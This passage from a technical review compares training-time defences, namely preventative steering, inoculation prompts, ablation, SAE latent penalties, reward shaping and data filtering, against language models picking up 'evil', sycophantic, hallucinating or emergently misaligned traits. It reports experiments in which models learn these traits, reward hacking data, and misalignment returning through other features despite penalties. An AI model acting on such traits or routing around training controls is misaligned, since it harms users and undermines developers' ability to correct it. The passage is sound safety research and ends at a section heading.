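Grant and colleagues ran the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 sequences of the strong "evil" data and computed the activation gradient at layer 20. They took the cosine between the negative gradient and the evil persona vector at each token and averaged it over the tokens after the prompt. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means an amplifying signal.

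Without a defence, the average was 0.0122, so the data were pushing the model further towards evil. Steering with the evil vector at ε = 2 changed the average to −0.0214, a signal that weakens the trait. Inoculation prompts that asked for evil responses brought it close to zero (0.0023), while with neutral prompts it was 0.0145.

Steering with a random vector of the same length also produced an attenuating signal along that vector's direction, and shifted the gradient along it by more than the evil vector shifted the gradient along the evil direction. But the signal along the random direction had been near zero without steering, so there was no amplification to reverse, and the signal along the evil direction remained amplifying. Almost any vector would produce an attenuating signal along its own direction, so such a signal is not by itself a sign of protection.

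The one-number model also makes two predictions about how the signal changes during training, and both were confirmed. As the weights compensate for the vector, the signal measured with the vector in place should shrink to zero. The signal measured on the same weights without the vector should be more amplifying than at the start, because the weights now supply too little of the trait.

| Training run | Condition during measurement | Cosine at the start | Cosine at the end |
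|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No vector | 0.0122 | −0.0041 |
| Preventative steering | With the vector | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
| Preventative steering | Without the vector | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |
| Inoculation prompts | With the prompts | 0.0016 | −0.0047 |

These figures come from the first 100 sequences, so the starting values differ slightly from those above. Steering acts most strongly at the beginning, which is consistent with the evil scores. The steered model's score levelled off early in training, whereas the score under inoculation prompts rose gradually.

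### From the gradient to the activations

The activation gradient does not directly give the movement of the activation, because training changes activations only through the weights. Let g_t be the gradient at token t, and let J_t be the matrix of derivatives that gives the response of that token's activation to each weight. One plain gradient step of size η changes the activation by approximately

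Δh_t ≈ −η J_t Σ_u J_uᵀ g_u

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The gradients at other tokens contribute to the change, and the matrices can turn a push in one direction into movement in another.

Grant and colleagues tested the connection by taking single training steps on 100 sequences, with and without steering, and measuring the change in activations with the vector removed. Steering turned the change away from evil in 88% of the sequences at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. After full training, activations on evil text had moved 5.7 units towards evil in the undefended model, 2.2 units towards evil in the inoculated model, and 7.0 units away from evil in the steered model, all relative to the original model.

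The steered model therefore has less activation along the evil direction than the original, as the one-number model predicts for a vector that supplies too much. Yet it scores 33.3 for evil, while the original scores 0. If activation along this direction determined how evil the model was, the steered model should be no more evil than the original. The steered model must have learned some of the behaviour through other features or layers, or in contexts that don't show up in the average. The researchers measured these activations on the training text rather than on the model's own answers, which may explain part of the mismatch.

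Evidence from other uses of steering is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports on the reverse arrangement, in which a steered model writes number sequences and a student model trains on them without steering. The student has to reproduce the vector's effect on its own, so its activations should move along +v. They did, reaching a similarity to the vector above 0.5 within 1,000 steps, even when the vector was random.

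*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, found that the learned update was nearly at right angles to the vector. It attributes this to a component of the vector that was irrelevant to correct answers, so the weights did not have to learn it. Its vectors were used to improve correctness rather than to block a trait, and an update in a space with thousands of dimensions can include a real step along −v while pointing mostly elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the weights always learn −εv.

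### Forcing and deleting the component

In a diagnostic experiment, Grant and colleagues tested whether the training signal along the evil direction matters for learning by forcing its sign or deleting it. Let s be the component of the negative gradient along the evil direction at one token. Forcing attenuation replaces s with −|s|, forcing amplification replaces it with +|s|, and deletion replaces it with zero. They applied each intervention at every token and in all 28 layers for one epoch. The table gives the evil scores after training on evil data.

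| Defence | Direction altered | Gradient unaltered | Forced to attenuate | Forced to amplify | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompts | Evil | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| None | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

Forcing the sign of this component almost completely determined whether the model learned the trait, while doing the same along a random direction had no effect. Training on harmless data left the evil score at zero without this intervention, but forcing amplification during that training raised it to 97.7.

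Forced amplification on evil data lowered coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, and on harmless data the evil model had a coherence of 47.5. One epoch of forced attenuation lowered coherence only to 81.8. When the researchers continued it for three epochs, the average activation along the evil direction went from −22.8 to −859.8 and the model produced meaningless text. The activations keep moving because a forced signal never fades. Ordinary steering is stable because its signal fades once the weights have compensated, and at ε = 2 the same activation settled near −30. However, steering at ε = 100 caused a similar runaway shift.

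Forcing can also make the average signal much larger, because it gives every token's component the same sign. Suppose that the components along v at four tokens are +4, −3, +5 and −4. They mostly cancel, so their average is +0.5. Forced attenuation makes all four negative, so the average becomes −4, which is eight times as large and opposite in sign. Deletion makes it 0. Grant and colleagues attribute the runaway activations to this loss of cancellation. The forcing experiment therefore shows that a strong, sustained push along the evil direction can control the trait, but not that ordinary training teaches the trait through the much weaker net push from the data.

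Deleting the component is a better test of that claim, and the model learned the trait almost as well without it. One possible reason is that deletion doesn't stop the activation from changing. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) points out that projecting a direction out of the activation gradient does not necessarily remove that direction from later activation changes.

For example, suppose the negative gradient is 0.2 along the trait and 1 along a second direction, and the shared weights turn half of any push along the second direction into movement along the trait. Ordinary training then moves the activation by 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 along the trait. Deleting the gradient's trait component still leaves a movement of 0.5. The model may also have learned evil through features that the vector doesn't cover, and the experiment can't tell these two explanations apart.

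Under preventative steering, deletion raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. Steering lowered the score by about 66 points without the deletion and about 46 with it, so roughly 70% of the protection remained. Altering the gradient along a random direction under steering gave scores between 20.8 and 31.0, so the rise to 43.2 is probably more than noise. Under inoculation prompts, deletion made no difference.

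Most of the change steering makes to the gradient lies outside the evil direction. When Grant and colleagues subtracted the undefended gradient from the steered one, a single direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of the difference, but its cosine with the evil vector was only 0.254. By their calculation, at most about 8% of the total change lies along the evil vector. The signal along the evil direction is therefore one cause of the protection, but something else accounts for most of it. These experiments cover one epoch, while the main training runs last three, so the shares could differ later in training.

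### Does the vector explain the trait away?

In the "explaining away" account of preventative steering, which Bhalla and colleagues describe for preference training, the vector raises the probability of responses that show the trait, and this accounts for the part of the reward that favours them. The account does not refer to gradient directions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly suggest that a prompt narrows the gap between the model's initial trait level and the level in the data, which reduces the pressure to learn the trait in general.

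If this account is right, the loss on evil responses should fall when the vector or prompt is present. Grant and colleagues measured the original model's average loss per token in nats, the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms.

| Added to the forward pass | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| Evil inoculation prompts | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 |
| Evil vector, ε = 2 | 3.968 |
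| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |

Inoculation prompts fit the explaining-away account, but the evil vector raised the loss at its main strength. At lower strengths, up to about ε = 1, the vector reduced the loss, which was lowest at ε = 0.75. The evil score after training kept falling well beyond ε = 1. In the one-number model, explaining the trait away corresponds to ε = 1, where no error remains. Steering strong enough to remove most of the evil goes past this point and relies on training to compensate for the excess.

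Some forms of the account remain possible despite this result. The loss is an average over all the response tokens, and the vector may make the openly evil words more likely while worsening the prediction of ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues leave open whether this happens. On Qwen3-4B, the vector at ε = 2 slightly lowered the loss, by 0.112, even though the gradient had already become attenuating. The one-number model allows for this combination when ε is between 1 and 2 on that model's own scale.

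The loss and the gradient are in any case closely linked. During steering, the activation at token t is h_t + εv. A small increase δ in the strength moves every activation by δv, and each of these movements changes the loss by δ times the inner product of that token's gradient with v. Adding them up and dividing by δ gives

dL/dε = Σ_t g_t · v

When the sum is negative, adding slightly more of the vector would lower the loss, so the signal along v is amplifying. When the sum is positive, the signal is attenuating. The loss is lowest where the sum changes from negative to positive, so the signal switches from amplifying to attenuating at that minimum.

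Grant and colleagues confirmed this on 44 curves covering two vectors, two datasets and several prompts. The summed signal changed sign within 0.06 of the strength at which the total loss was lowest. The average cosine was less accurate, off by up to 0.41, because it weights every token equally, however small its gradient.

The formula holds for any vector, so it also explains the random control. Nothing in the data favors moving along a random direction, so the loss along it is lowest near ε = 0. Adding the vector at any appreciable strength therefore raises the loss and produces an attenuating signal. The formula also shows that the loss and gradient explanations are compatible. The loss measures the size of the model's errors, while the gradient along v measures whether more or less of v would reduce them. But because the formula is true by definition, the agreement between the two is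 not evidence that either one causes the protection.

The effect of inoculation prompts can be measured on the same scale. Adding the evil prompts moved the loss minimum along the evil vector from ε = 0.75 to ε = 0.25, which suggests that the prompts supplied most, but not all, of the shift the data required in that direction. This may be why prompts protect a fresh model but barely reduce evil in a model that already has the trait. Prompting an already evil model to be evil probably adds little, whereas a vector adds the same amount to any model.

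### Forecasting success from the gradient

The cosine can be measured before any fine-tuning, so a developer could use it to identify a vector that will fail. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would suppress sycophancy but the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. At ε = 5, the evil vector made the signal strongly attenuating along both trait directions, reaching −0.037 or lower. The sycophancy vector brought the signal to nearly −0.044 along its own direction, but left the signal along the evil direction amplifying at layer 20, at 0.007.

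Across other traits and models, the size of the signal poorly predicted how well steering defended against the trait. The table uses the steering strengths from the behavioural tests and is ordered from the most attenuating signal to the least. Ordinary training raised the trait's score, and the last column gives the share of that increase that steering prevented, calculated from Grant and colleagues' scores.

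| Trait and model | Cosine without the vector | Cosine with the vector | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 39% |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 100% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 17% |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0112 | −0.0248 | 33% |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0055 | −0.0238 | 100% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 62% |
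| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 0.0186 | −0.0233 | 53% |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 64% |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | All |

Hallucination is the clearest false positive, because the training signal reversed strongly but the vector defended only weakly against the trait. For Spanish, the vector blocked the trait completely even though the signal still slightly amplified it at ε = 2. That strength falls in a narrow range where the loss briefly stops rising, and the cosine was strongly negative on either side (−0.0923 at ε = 1.5 and −0.0534 at ε = 3). A developer who tested only ε = 2 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the vector.

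Without a defence, the model learned sycophancy even though the signal along the sycophancy vector was slightly attenuating. The same happened with hallucination on Qwen3-4B, where the signal was attenuating at all five layers tested. Like the deletion experiment, these cases show that a model can learn a trait without an amplifying signal along its persona vector.

On Qwen3-4B, a slightly different statistic, the cosine of the averaged gradient, did distinguish a success from a failure before training. For pirate speech, the signal reversed and steering cut the trait from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, there was no amplifying signal to reverse, and steering had almost no effect. Grant and colleagues describe the cosine as a diagnostic that takes little compute but not a guarantee, and the exceptions support that description.

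### How ablation differs

Concept ablation also removes the gradient component along v, but deleting only that component leaves the concept in the forward pass. Later layers can still use it and learn to rely on it, and it still affects the loss. This difference could explain why deleting the gradient component hardly changed the evil score while Nadaf's ablation eliminated emergent misalignment, though the two experiments also used different models, datasets and numbers of directions.

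*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares ablation with a penalty that makes the later part of a model insensitive to a concept while leaving the concept in place. For a linear readout, a very strong penalty produces the same training path as ablation. Deleting the gradient component, by contrast, leaves the later layers as sensitive to the concept as before and removes only the signal that would pass this sensitivity back to earlier layers.

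The method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also leaves the activations intact. It finds the weight update closest to the ordinary one while keeping the unwanted component of the weights fixed, to a first approximation. Deletion does not guarantee that this component stays fixed, even approximately.

In the one-number model, ablation stops the trait from contributing to the output whatever the value of b, so the training signal on b is zero and b stays where it started. A model that already has the trait therefore keeps it, whereas steering would reduce it. The loss also stays at 0.5 however long training continues, while under steering it can fall to zero. A real model can reduce the remaining error through other features, and in the linear analysis in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the only way around the projection is to restore the concept elsewhere.

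## Do methods that leave the internals alone do as well?

The case for ablation, preventative steering and penalties on latents depends on a claim about the model's internals. A developer can also try to prevent unwanted learning by changing the prompts, the training examples or the reward, without editing any activations. If these changes lead to the same held-out behaviour as an internal intervention, that behaviour is weak evidence for an explanation based on one representation.

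A result supports an explanation only to the extent that it would be less likely if the explanation were wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks blocking a direction has a 0.9 probability of reducing misalignment if the direction carries it, and a 0.3 probability if it doesn't. Seeing a reduction then triples the odds that the direction carries misalignment. If many unrelated changes to training also reduce misalignment, the researcher might raise the 0.3 to 0.8, and the same result would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

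Equal results don't refute the representation account either, because a prompt may work through the same direction as a vector. The comparisons are most informative when the methods' results differ.

### One account of four methods

Bhalla and colleagues offer a common explanation for activation steering, inoculation prompting, data filtering and reward shaping. It starts from a model that gives response y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x) before training. Training looks for a new policy π that maximises

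E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily it is penalized.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. For any one prompt, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) must therefore be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

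π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Bhalla and colleagues then treat the reward as a sum of terms log c_i(x, y), where c_i scores how strongly the response shows concept i. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) ∏ c_i(x, y)^(1/β)

If people happened to prefer responses with an unwanted concept u, the product contains a factor for u. Each method tries to cancel that factor in a different place:

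- Reward shaping subtracts λs_u from the reward, where s_u estimates log c_u. Setting λ to 1 cancels the factor, and a larger λ penalises the concept.
- Activation steering adds the concept's vector during training, so that the model already finds responses with the concept more likely.
- Inoculation prompting does the same with an instruction.
- Data filtering removes or downweights the examples, or the words within them, in which the concept accounts for the preference.

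The account assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. Suppose a model uses tables in half its responses and, independently, emojis in half. With β = 1, the reward triples the relative probability of a response with a table and doubles that of one with emojis. Training then raises the share of responses with tables to 75% and the share with emojis to 67%. Cancelling the emoji factor returns the emoji share to 50% and leaves the table share at 75%.

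Now suppose the original model uses both tables and emojis in 40% of responses, neither in 40%, and only one of them in the rest. Training raises table use to 82% and emoji use to 79%. Cancelling the emoji factor lowers emoji use only to 65%, because rewarding tables also increases emoji use. It also lowers table use to 75%, although the developer wasn't targeting tables.

Most of the experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response without a separate reward model. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Let ΔA be the amount by which the vector or prompt alone raises it. The corrected loss for a pair is

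L = −log σ(βΔ + λΔA), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

At the start, Δ is zero, so without a correction the pair's gradient has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. If λΔA is 2, the weight falls to σ(−2), or about 0.12, and the model learns less from the pair. Because the weight applies to the whole pair, the model at this point also learns less about anything else that distinguishes the two responses, such as accuracy.

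The account does not depend on how the model represents a concept, so a word search could supply c_u just as well as an internal feature. The formula describes an ideal endpoint, so methods that are equivalent under it can still differ in practice. It also fits strong preventative steering poorly, since Grant and colleagues found that such steering can make responses with the trait less likely instead of more likely.

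### Five planted traits

To test the account, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of bringing up goblins. They trained the model first on supervised examples and then on preference pairs, both from Dolci, the open data behind the Olmo models. They rewrote about 5% of the supervised responses to show the trait. They replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected response was neutral. The supervised stage was necessary because preference training rarely teaches a behaviour that the model never shows. The goblin model mentioned goblins in half of its responses to OLMES, a set of general capability tests.

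The researchers then repeated the preference training with each of the four methods. For the goblin habit, the inoculation prompt asked the model to use the word "goblin" three to six times. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, though by different amounts for different traits. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for broad traits, probably because cheerfulness affects a whole response, while the goblin habit involves only a few words.

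Steering had no special advantage here, even though the setting suited it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the separate examples used to compute each trait's direction, so the directions probably matched the planted traits unusually well. When used as detectors, the directions reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 or more on held-out prompts.

As on AxBench, good detection didn't guarantee good steering. The direction for conflict avoidance had an F1 score of 0.97, but its best steering score was only 0.20 out of 2, compared with 1.58 for overconfidence. For reward shaping, a direction only has to detect the concept in a response. For steering, it also has to change what the model does, which a developer has to test separately.

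### Formatting habits

The planted traits were artificial, so Bhalla and colleagues then studied habits that models learn from the unmodified Dolci preference data. They chose bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables, which a program can count without a judge. Each run targeted one habit. A recovery of 0% meant the habit was as common as after ordinary DPO, and 100% meant it was back to its level before DPO.

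The methods tested for detecting or steering each habit included SAE latents, mean differences, probes and ReFT. Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, usually with little loss of accuracy on OLMES. Activation steering and inoculation prompting did less well overall.

This ranking doesn't measure selectivity, though, because it averages the recovery of habits other than the one each run targeted. A method that suppresses formatting in general therefore scores well. When the researchers measured targeted and untargeted habits separately, the untargeted habits generally fell strongly too, whichever method they used. A linear probe trained to detect one habit behaved more like a detector of formatting as a whole.

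Filtering and reward shaping with SAE latents were more selective, but they reduced formatting less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that an SAE splits a habit into narrow latents, such as separate ones for bold text in Markdown and in LaTeX. A correction based on a few of these latents leaves other habits alone, but it misses some cases of the habit it targets.

The side effects are what we would expect from the example with tables and emojis. They also show that working on the data or the reward still requires choosing the right concept, since a filter can target the wrong one just as a steering vector can.

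### Refusals

Preference training on Dolci also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reverse this in two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion). The appendix lists a preference dataset from the Tulu 3 project for the 70B model, but a figure caption lists Dolci for all four. They wanted the models to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, including those that only sound dangerous.

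Reward shaping was the only method that achieved this fairly consistently across the models. Filtering can at most stop the data from teaching compliance, whereas reward shaping can produce a net reward for refusal if the developer raises λ past the point where it cancels the data's penalty. The developer can vary λ to choose how much general capability to trade for more refusals.

The researchers left inoculation prompting out of these results because it didn't improve them consistently, and often didn't improve them at all. They don't establish why, so the problem may be their prompts or the method itself.

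Activation steering worked poorly when applied to the chosen responses, and the refusal vector had less effect on the model after training. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses, where the data sometimes teach the model to avoid refusing, worked better. The proposed explanation is that adding a vector at one layer forces the model to use a particular pathway, and training then favours changes that work around it. A correction to the reward does not specify how the weights should account for it.

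If that explanation is right, the most effective method here is also the one that requires the fewest assumptions about the model's internals. Reward shaping in these experiments computed its score from internal features, but a developer could justify it by checking that the score detects refusals, without showing that the model uses the same features to decide whether to refuse.

All the methods struggled with rarer behaviours. Ordinary DPO on Dolci made Llama-3.1-8B more sycophantic about physics, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at recognising test questions and more likely to invent links to sensitive resources. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering the questionable fan fiction out of the preference data didn't fully prevent the model from becoming more willing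 to write it. The researchers found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier supervised data, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

### Inoculation prompts against steering vectors

In Grant and colleagues' version of inoculation prompting, each training example begins with a prompt drawn at random from a small set. Larger sets give weaker protection.

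Comparing a prompt with a vector is difficult because either can be made stronger. Grant and colleagues therefore matched them by how much of the harmless capitals habit the model still learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 54.8% of its letters in capitals with a set of three prompts, close to the 50.8% it wrote after steering at ε = 2. They used these settings for the main comparison and looked for similar matches on other models.

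| Test, scored for the trait from 0 to 100 | No defence | Inoculation prompts | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild "evil" data, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Strong "evil" data, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Strong "evil" data, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 0.9 | 55.8 |
| Hallucination data, Qwen3-4B | 99.2 | 56.3 | 98.5 |
| Strong "evil" data, Qwen2.5-7B already trained to be evil | 91.4 | 90.7 | 30.4 |

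On a fresh Qwen2.5-7B, steering and prompting prevented about the same amount of evil behaviour, with similar side effects. Good behaviour after steering is the weakest evidence about the evil direction in this case, because a few sentences of English worked as well. The prompts did much better on Llama and on hallucination. A prompt can change many features at once, while a vector has to capture the trait in one direction at one layer.

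The prompts had to be relevant to lower the evil score much. Random sentences left 97% of the score seen without a defense and neutral instructions left 95%, much like the random vectors in the steering experiments. Prompts asking for sycophancy left 66% on average, but individual models' scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. One sycophancy prompt therefore gave strong protection even though it named the wrong trait, which would be hard to predict from the trait's name.

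The methods differ most clearly in the last row of the table, where steering greatly reduced a trait that the model already had and the set of three prompts hardly changed it. Single prompts did somewhat better than the set in a milder test, where the model started with an evil score of 34.3. They lowered the score by an average of 8.7 points, while steering lowered it to 2.1. The prompts don't reproduce steering's effect on an existing trait, so this effect is better evidence than prevention alone that steering acts on the trait direction in its own way. The effect doesn't show that ordinary training teaches the trait through that direction.

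### Four more settings

Experiments in four other settings in 2026 were more favourable to steering. In one, a model learned to solve mathematics problems from answers in Spanish, French and German. Adding the Spanish vector during training suppressed Spanish more than the best of several inoculation prompts did. Subtracting the vector made the model use more Spanish, as the one-number model of compensation predicts, while a prompt telling it never to speak Spanish didn't have that effect.

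In a second setting, Gemma 2B learned sycophancy from a dataset in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. A vector built from prompts similar to the task almost eliminated the sycophancy, but one built from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting. The source of the vector therefore mattered as much as the choice between a vector and a prompt.

The remaining two settings tested for emergent misalignment after training on obvious lies and on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Both methods reduced misaligned answers to zero. But without either method, the models gave misaligned answers only 2.6% and 1.4% of the time, and the test had only eight questions.

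These tests can't distinguish between the methods. If a model answers each of the eight questions 100 times, a rate of 1.4% is about 11 misaligned answers out of 800, and all of them could come from a single question. More answers would measure the rate on those eight questions more precisely, but the rate on other questions can be very different. Betley and colleagues found a much lower rate on a broader set. And if two methods both score zero, the test can't show which is stronger, even if the fall to zero is real.

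### Comparisons with a latent penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM, their penalty on selected SAE latents, with four other defences. Two of these, inoculation prompting and KL regularisation, leave the internals alone. KL regularisation adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. The other two were preventative steering and test-time steering, which edits the activations of the finished model. For test-time steering, they tried directions from SAE latents and from a linear probe and reported whichever did better.

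The researchers trained models on six kinds of bad advice or vulnerable code and varied the strength of each defence. For each strength, they plotted the share of emergent misalignment removed against the change in how well the model performed the narrow harmful task. BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than all four alternatives at a similar level of task performance. The researchers then repeated the comparison between BLOCK-EM and KL regularisation, counting incoherent answers as well as misaligned ones, so that a method couldn't appear safe merely because the model produced nonsense.

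KL regularisation typically reduced task performance more than BLOCK-EM did for the same reduction in misalignment. This makes sense because the task, giving bad financial advice, is itself a departure from the original model's outputs. The KL penalty therefore discourages both the task and broad misalignment, whereas BLOCK-EM constrains only the selected latents.

Of these comparisons, this one gives the strongest support for working on internal features. A general restriction on outputs and a prompt both did worse than a restriction on 20 latents chosen by causal tests, so the choice of latents seems to help. The evidence is still limited. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their own method, BLOCK-EM, and the 29 test prompts resemble the 44 they used to choose the latents. The paper describes no comparable search for the best prompt or vector, so better versions of the alternatives might narrow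 the gap.

### Why the rankings differ

The studies asked the methods to prevent different things and to preserve different things.

| Comparison | Training data | What the model should keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues, formatting | Large preference dataset | General capability | Reward shaping and token filtering lead |
| Bhalla and colleagues, refusals | Large preference datasets | General capability and answers to harmless requests | Reward shaping leads; inoculation gives no consistent gain |
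| Grant and colleagues | Responses that openly show one trait | A harmless habit, for matching strengths | Depends on the model, the trait and whether the model already has it |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Narrow harmful tasks | The harmful task itself | BLOCK-EM leads |

Methods can rank in the opposite order depending on how a study defines success. In their comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu count it against a defence if it stops a model from learning the narrow harmful task, although some developers would welcome that result.

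Small choices in the protocol can matter just as much. On sycophancy data, Grant and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 94.1 to an average of 5.6 with a single fixed inoculation prompt, but only to 41.1 with their set of three. Steering reduced it to 37.1. Inoculation therefore does far better than steering when one prompt is used, but slightly worse when three are. On the evil data, however, single prompts also blocked the capitals habit, so using one isn't simply better.

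The task also depends on the form of the training data. In supervised fine-tuning on openly evil responses, one instruction can account for what is wrong with every example. A preference dataset such as Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs that differ in many ways at once, and only some of those pairs teach the unwanted behaviour. A method that scores each response separately, such as reward shaping, can correct the relevant pairs more than the others. The difference in data may explain why inoculation prompting did so much better for Grant and colleagues than it did on refusals, but nobody has tested the same prompts, vectors and reward corrections on both kinds of data.

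## Does the unwanted behaviour return by another route?

Most comparisons so far tested a model once, after a short training run and with one kind of prompt. A defence can pass such a test even if the model would learn the unwanted behaviour with more training, or already shows it in contexts the test leaves out. Either would be rerouting, in which the model learns the blocked behaviour through other features, layers or contexts.

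### Longer training under a penalty

BLOCK-EM, the penalty on 20 causally tested SAE latents, worked well for one epoch. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice for several epochs with the penalty still applied. Misalignment returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to the held-out prompts were misaligned after two epochs. In the one-epoch runs, a weaker penalty of λ = 1,000 had held the rate to 21%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the longer runs used a constant learning rate instead of a falling one, but misalignment rose from epoch to epoch within the longer runs too.

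The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so training had not simply pushed the 20 latents past their limits. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations: the latents changed meaning, later layers bypassed the constraint, or the set of 20 was incomplete.

The SAE is a fixed dictionary, but the model keeps changing during training. If a latent no longer does what it did in the original model, suppressing it may no longer block misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this unlikely to be the main cause. Earlier work found that SAE features mostly keep their function between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and the SAE still reconstructed the layer-20 activations accurately throughout the longer training.

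Both pieces of evidence are indirect. Suppose one latent stands for malice and another for sarcasm, and training swaps their effects on the later layers. The SAE would reconstruct every activation as well as before, but a penalty on the "malice" latent would now restrain sarcasm. Steering the retrained model with the original 20 latents would show whether they still had their old effects, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu reuse the scores from the original search.

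Their test of the second explanation is also evidence about the first. They again froze layers 21 to 32, and misalignment still returned. The frozen layers process any given activation exactly as they did in the original model, which rules out the swap between malice and sarcasm. Any change in the answers must also have come through the activations at layer 20. Misalignment can therefore return without a bypass in the later layers, though a bypass may contribute when those layers are not frozen.

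Ustaomeroglu and Qu also patched activations from the original model into the model whose misalignment had returned after two epochs. In one experiment they patched only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. Patches at early layers reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or later. They treat this as weak evidence that the early layers are responsible. The method itself produces some of the difference, because a patch at layer 30 can affect the answer only through the last two layers, while a patch at layer 5 affects every layer after it.

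In the other, more informative patching experiment, they replaced the newest token's activation at layer 20 with the one the original model computes for the same text, at every step of generation. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, although layers 21 to 32 kept their trained weights. The later layers evidently can't produce the misalignment without the changes that training made to the earlier layers. Because the patch replaces the whole activation, it doesn't identify the features responsible.

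The remaining explanation is that the original set of latents was incomplete. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the search on the retrained model, they found 20 latents that could still influence misalignment. Their average steering score (induction plus repair) was 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20. The score may be lower partly because the retrained model had less misalignment to repair. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then penalised a combined set of 100 latents from both searches. Misalignment was lower than with the original set at each penalty strength and throughout training, but they don't show that the larger set stops it from returning.

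The larger set may have helped simply because it was larger. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared 15 sets of latents in one-epoch training, bigger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and the source of the latents made little difference at a given size. Penalising 100 latents chosen without using the retrained model would show whether the newly found ones help beyond making the set larger.

Incomplete coverage is still the best supported of the three explanations, mainly because of the runs with frozen layers. But the penalty could be missing contexts as well as features. It applies only to financial-advice responses, so the activations of the same 20 latents could stay low on that text and rise on the held-out prompts. Measuring them on those prompts would distinguish missed contexts from missed features.

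### A steering vector with less effect

Bhalla and colleagues found that steering with a refusal vector during preference training reduced the vector's influence on the finished model. Their evidence comes from dose-response curves, which plot how often the model refuses against the amount of the vector added. Recomputing the vector from the trained model recovered only some of the lost effect, so a shift in the refusal direction can't fully explain the loss.

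They suggest that training works around the edit because "the model has an incentive to fight the intervention". When the edit opposes the behaviour that the data reinforce, training can lower the loss by making the later layers respond less to the vector.

Adding one variable to the one-number model of compensation can show this. Let b be the extra refusal the weights supply, and let s be the later layers' sensitivity to the vector, which starts at 1. Suppose the developer subtracts 2 units of refusal during training, hoping the weights will learn to supply them. If the data favour no change in the total, the loss is ½(b − 2s)².

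With s fixed at 1, training raises b to 2, as the developer intended. If training can also change s, each gradient step changes s twice as much as b, and training ends at b = 0.4 and s = 0.2, so the weights supply a fifth of the intended refusal and the vector has a fifth of its original effect.

Later layers don't always adapt this much. Grant and colleagues found that preventative steering removed about as much evil from an already evil model as it prevented in a fresh one. If the later layers had mostly learned to ignore the vector, the already evil model would have kept more of the trait.

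Steering the rejected responses worked better, and the same explanation suggests why. When the rejected response is a refusal, adding the refusal vector is meant to account for it, so that training does less to unlearn refusal in the weights. The vector no longer has to push the model against what the data reward, so there should be less pressure to work around the vector. The dose-response curves after this training were closer to those after reward shaping and data filtering.

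This explanation is plausible, but the loss function doesn't clearly support it. Making the rejected refusal more likely also makes the pair look further from the preference in the data, which could increase the pressure against refusing. Bhalla and colleagues also don't trace a new pathway inside the model. They infer the workaround from curves showing that the vector lost influence.

### Behaviour that depends on the context

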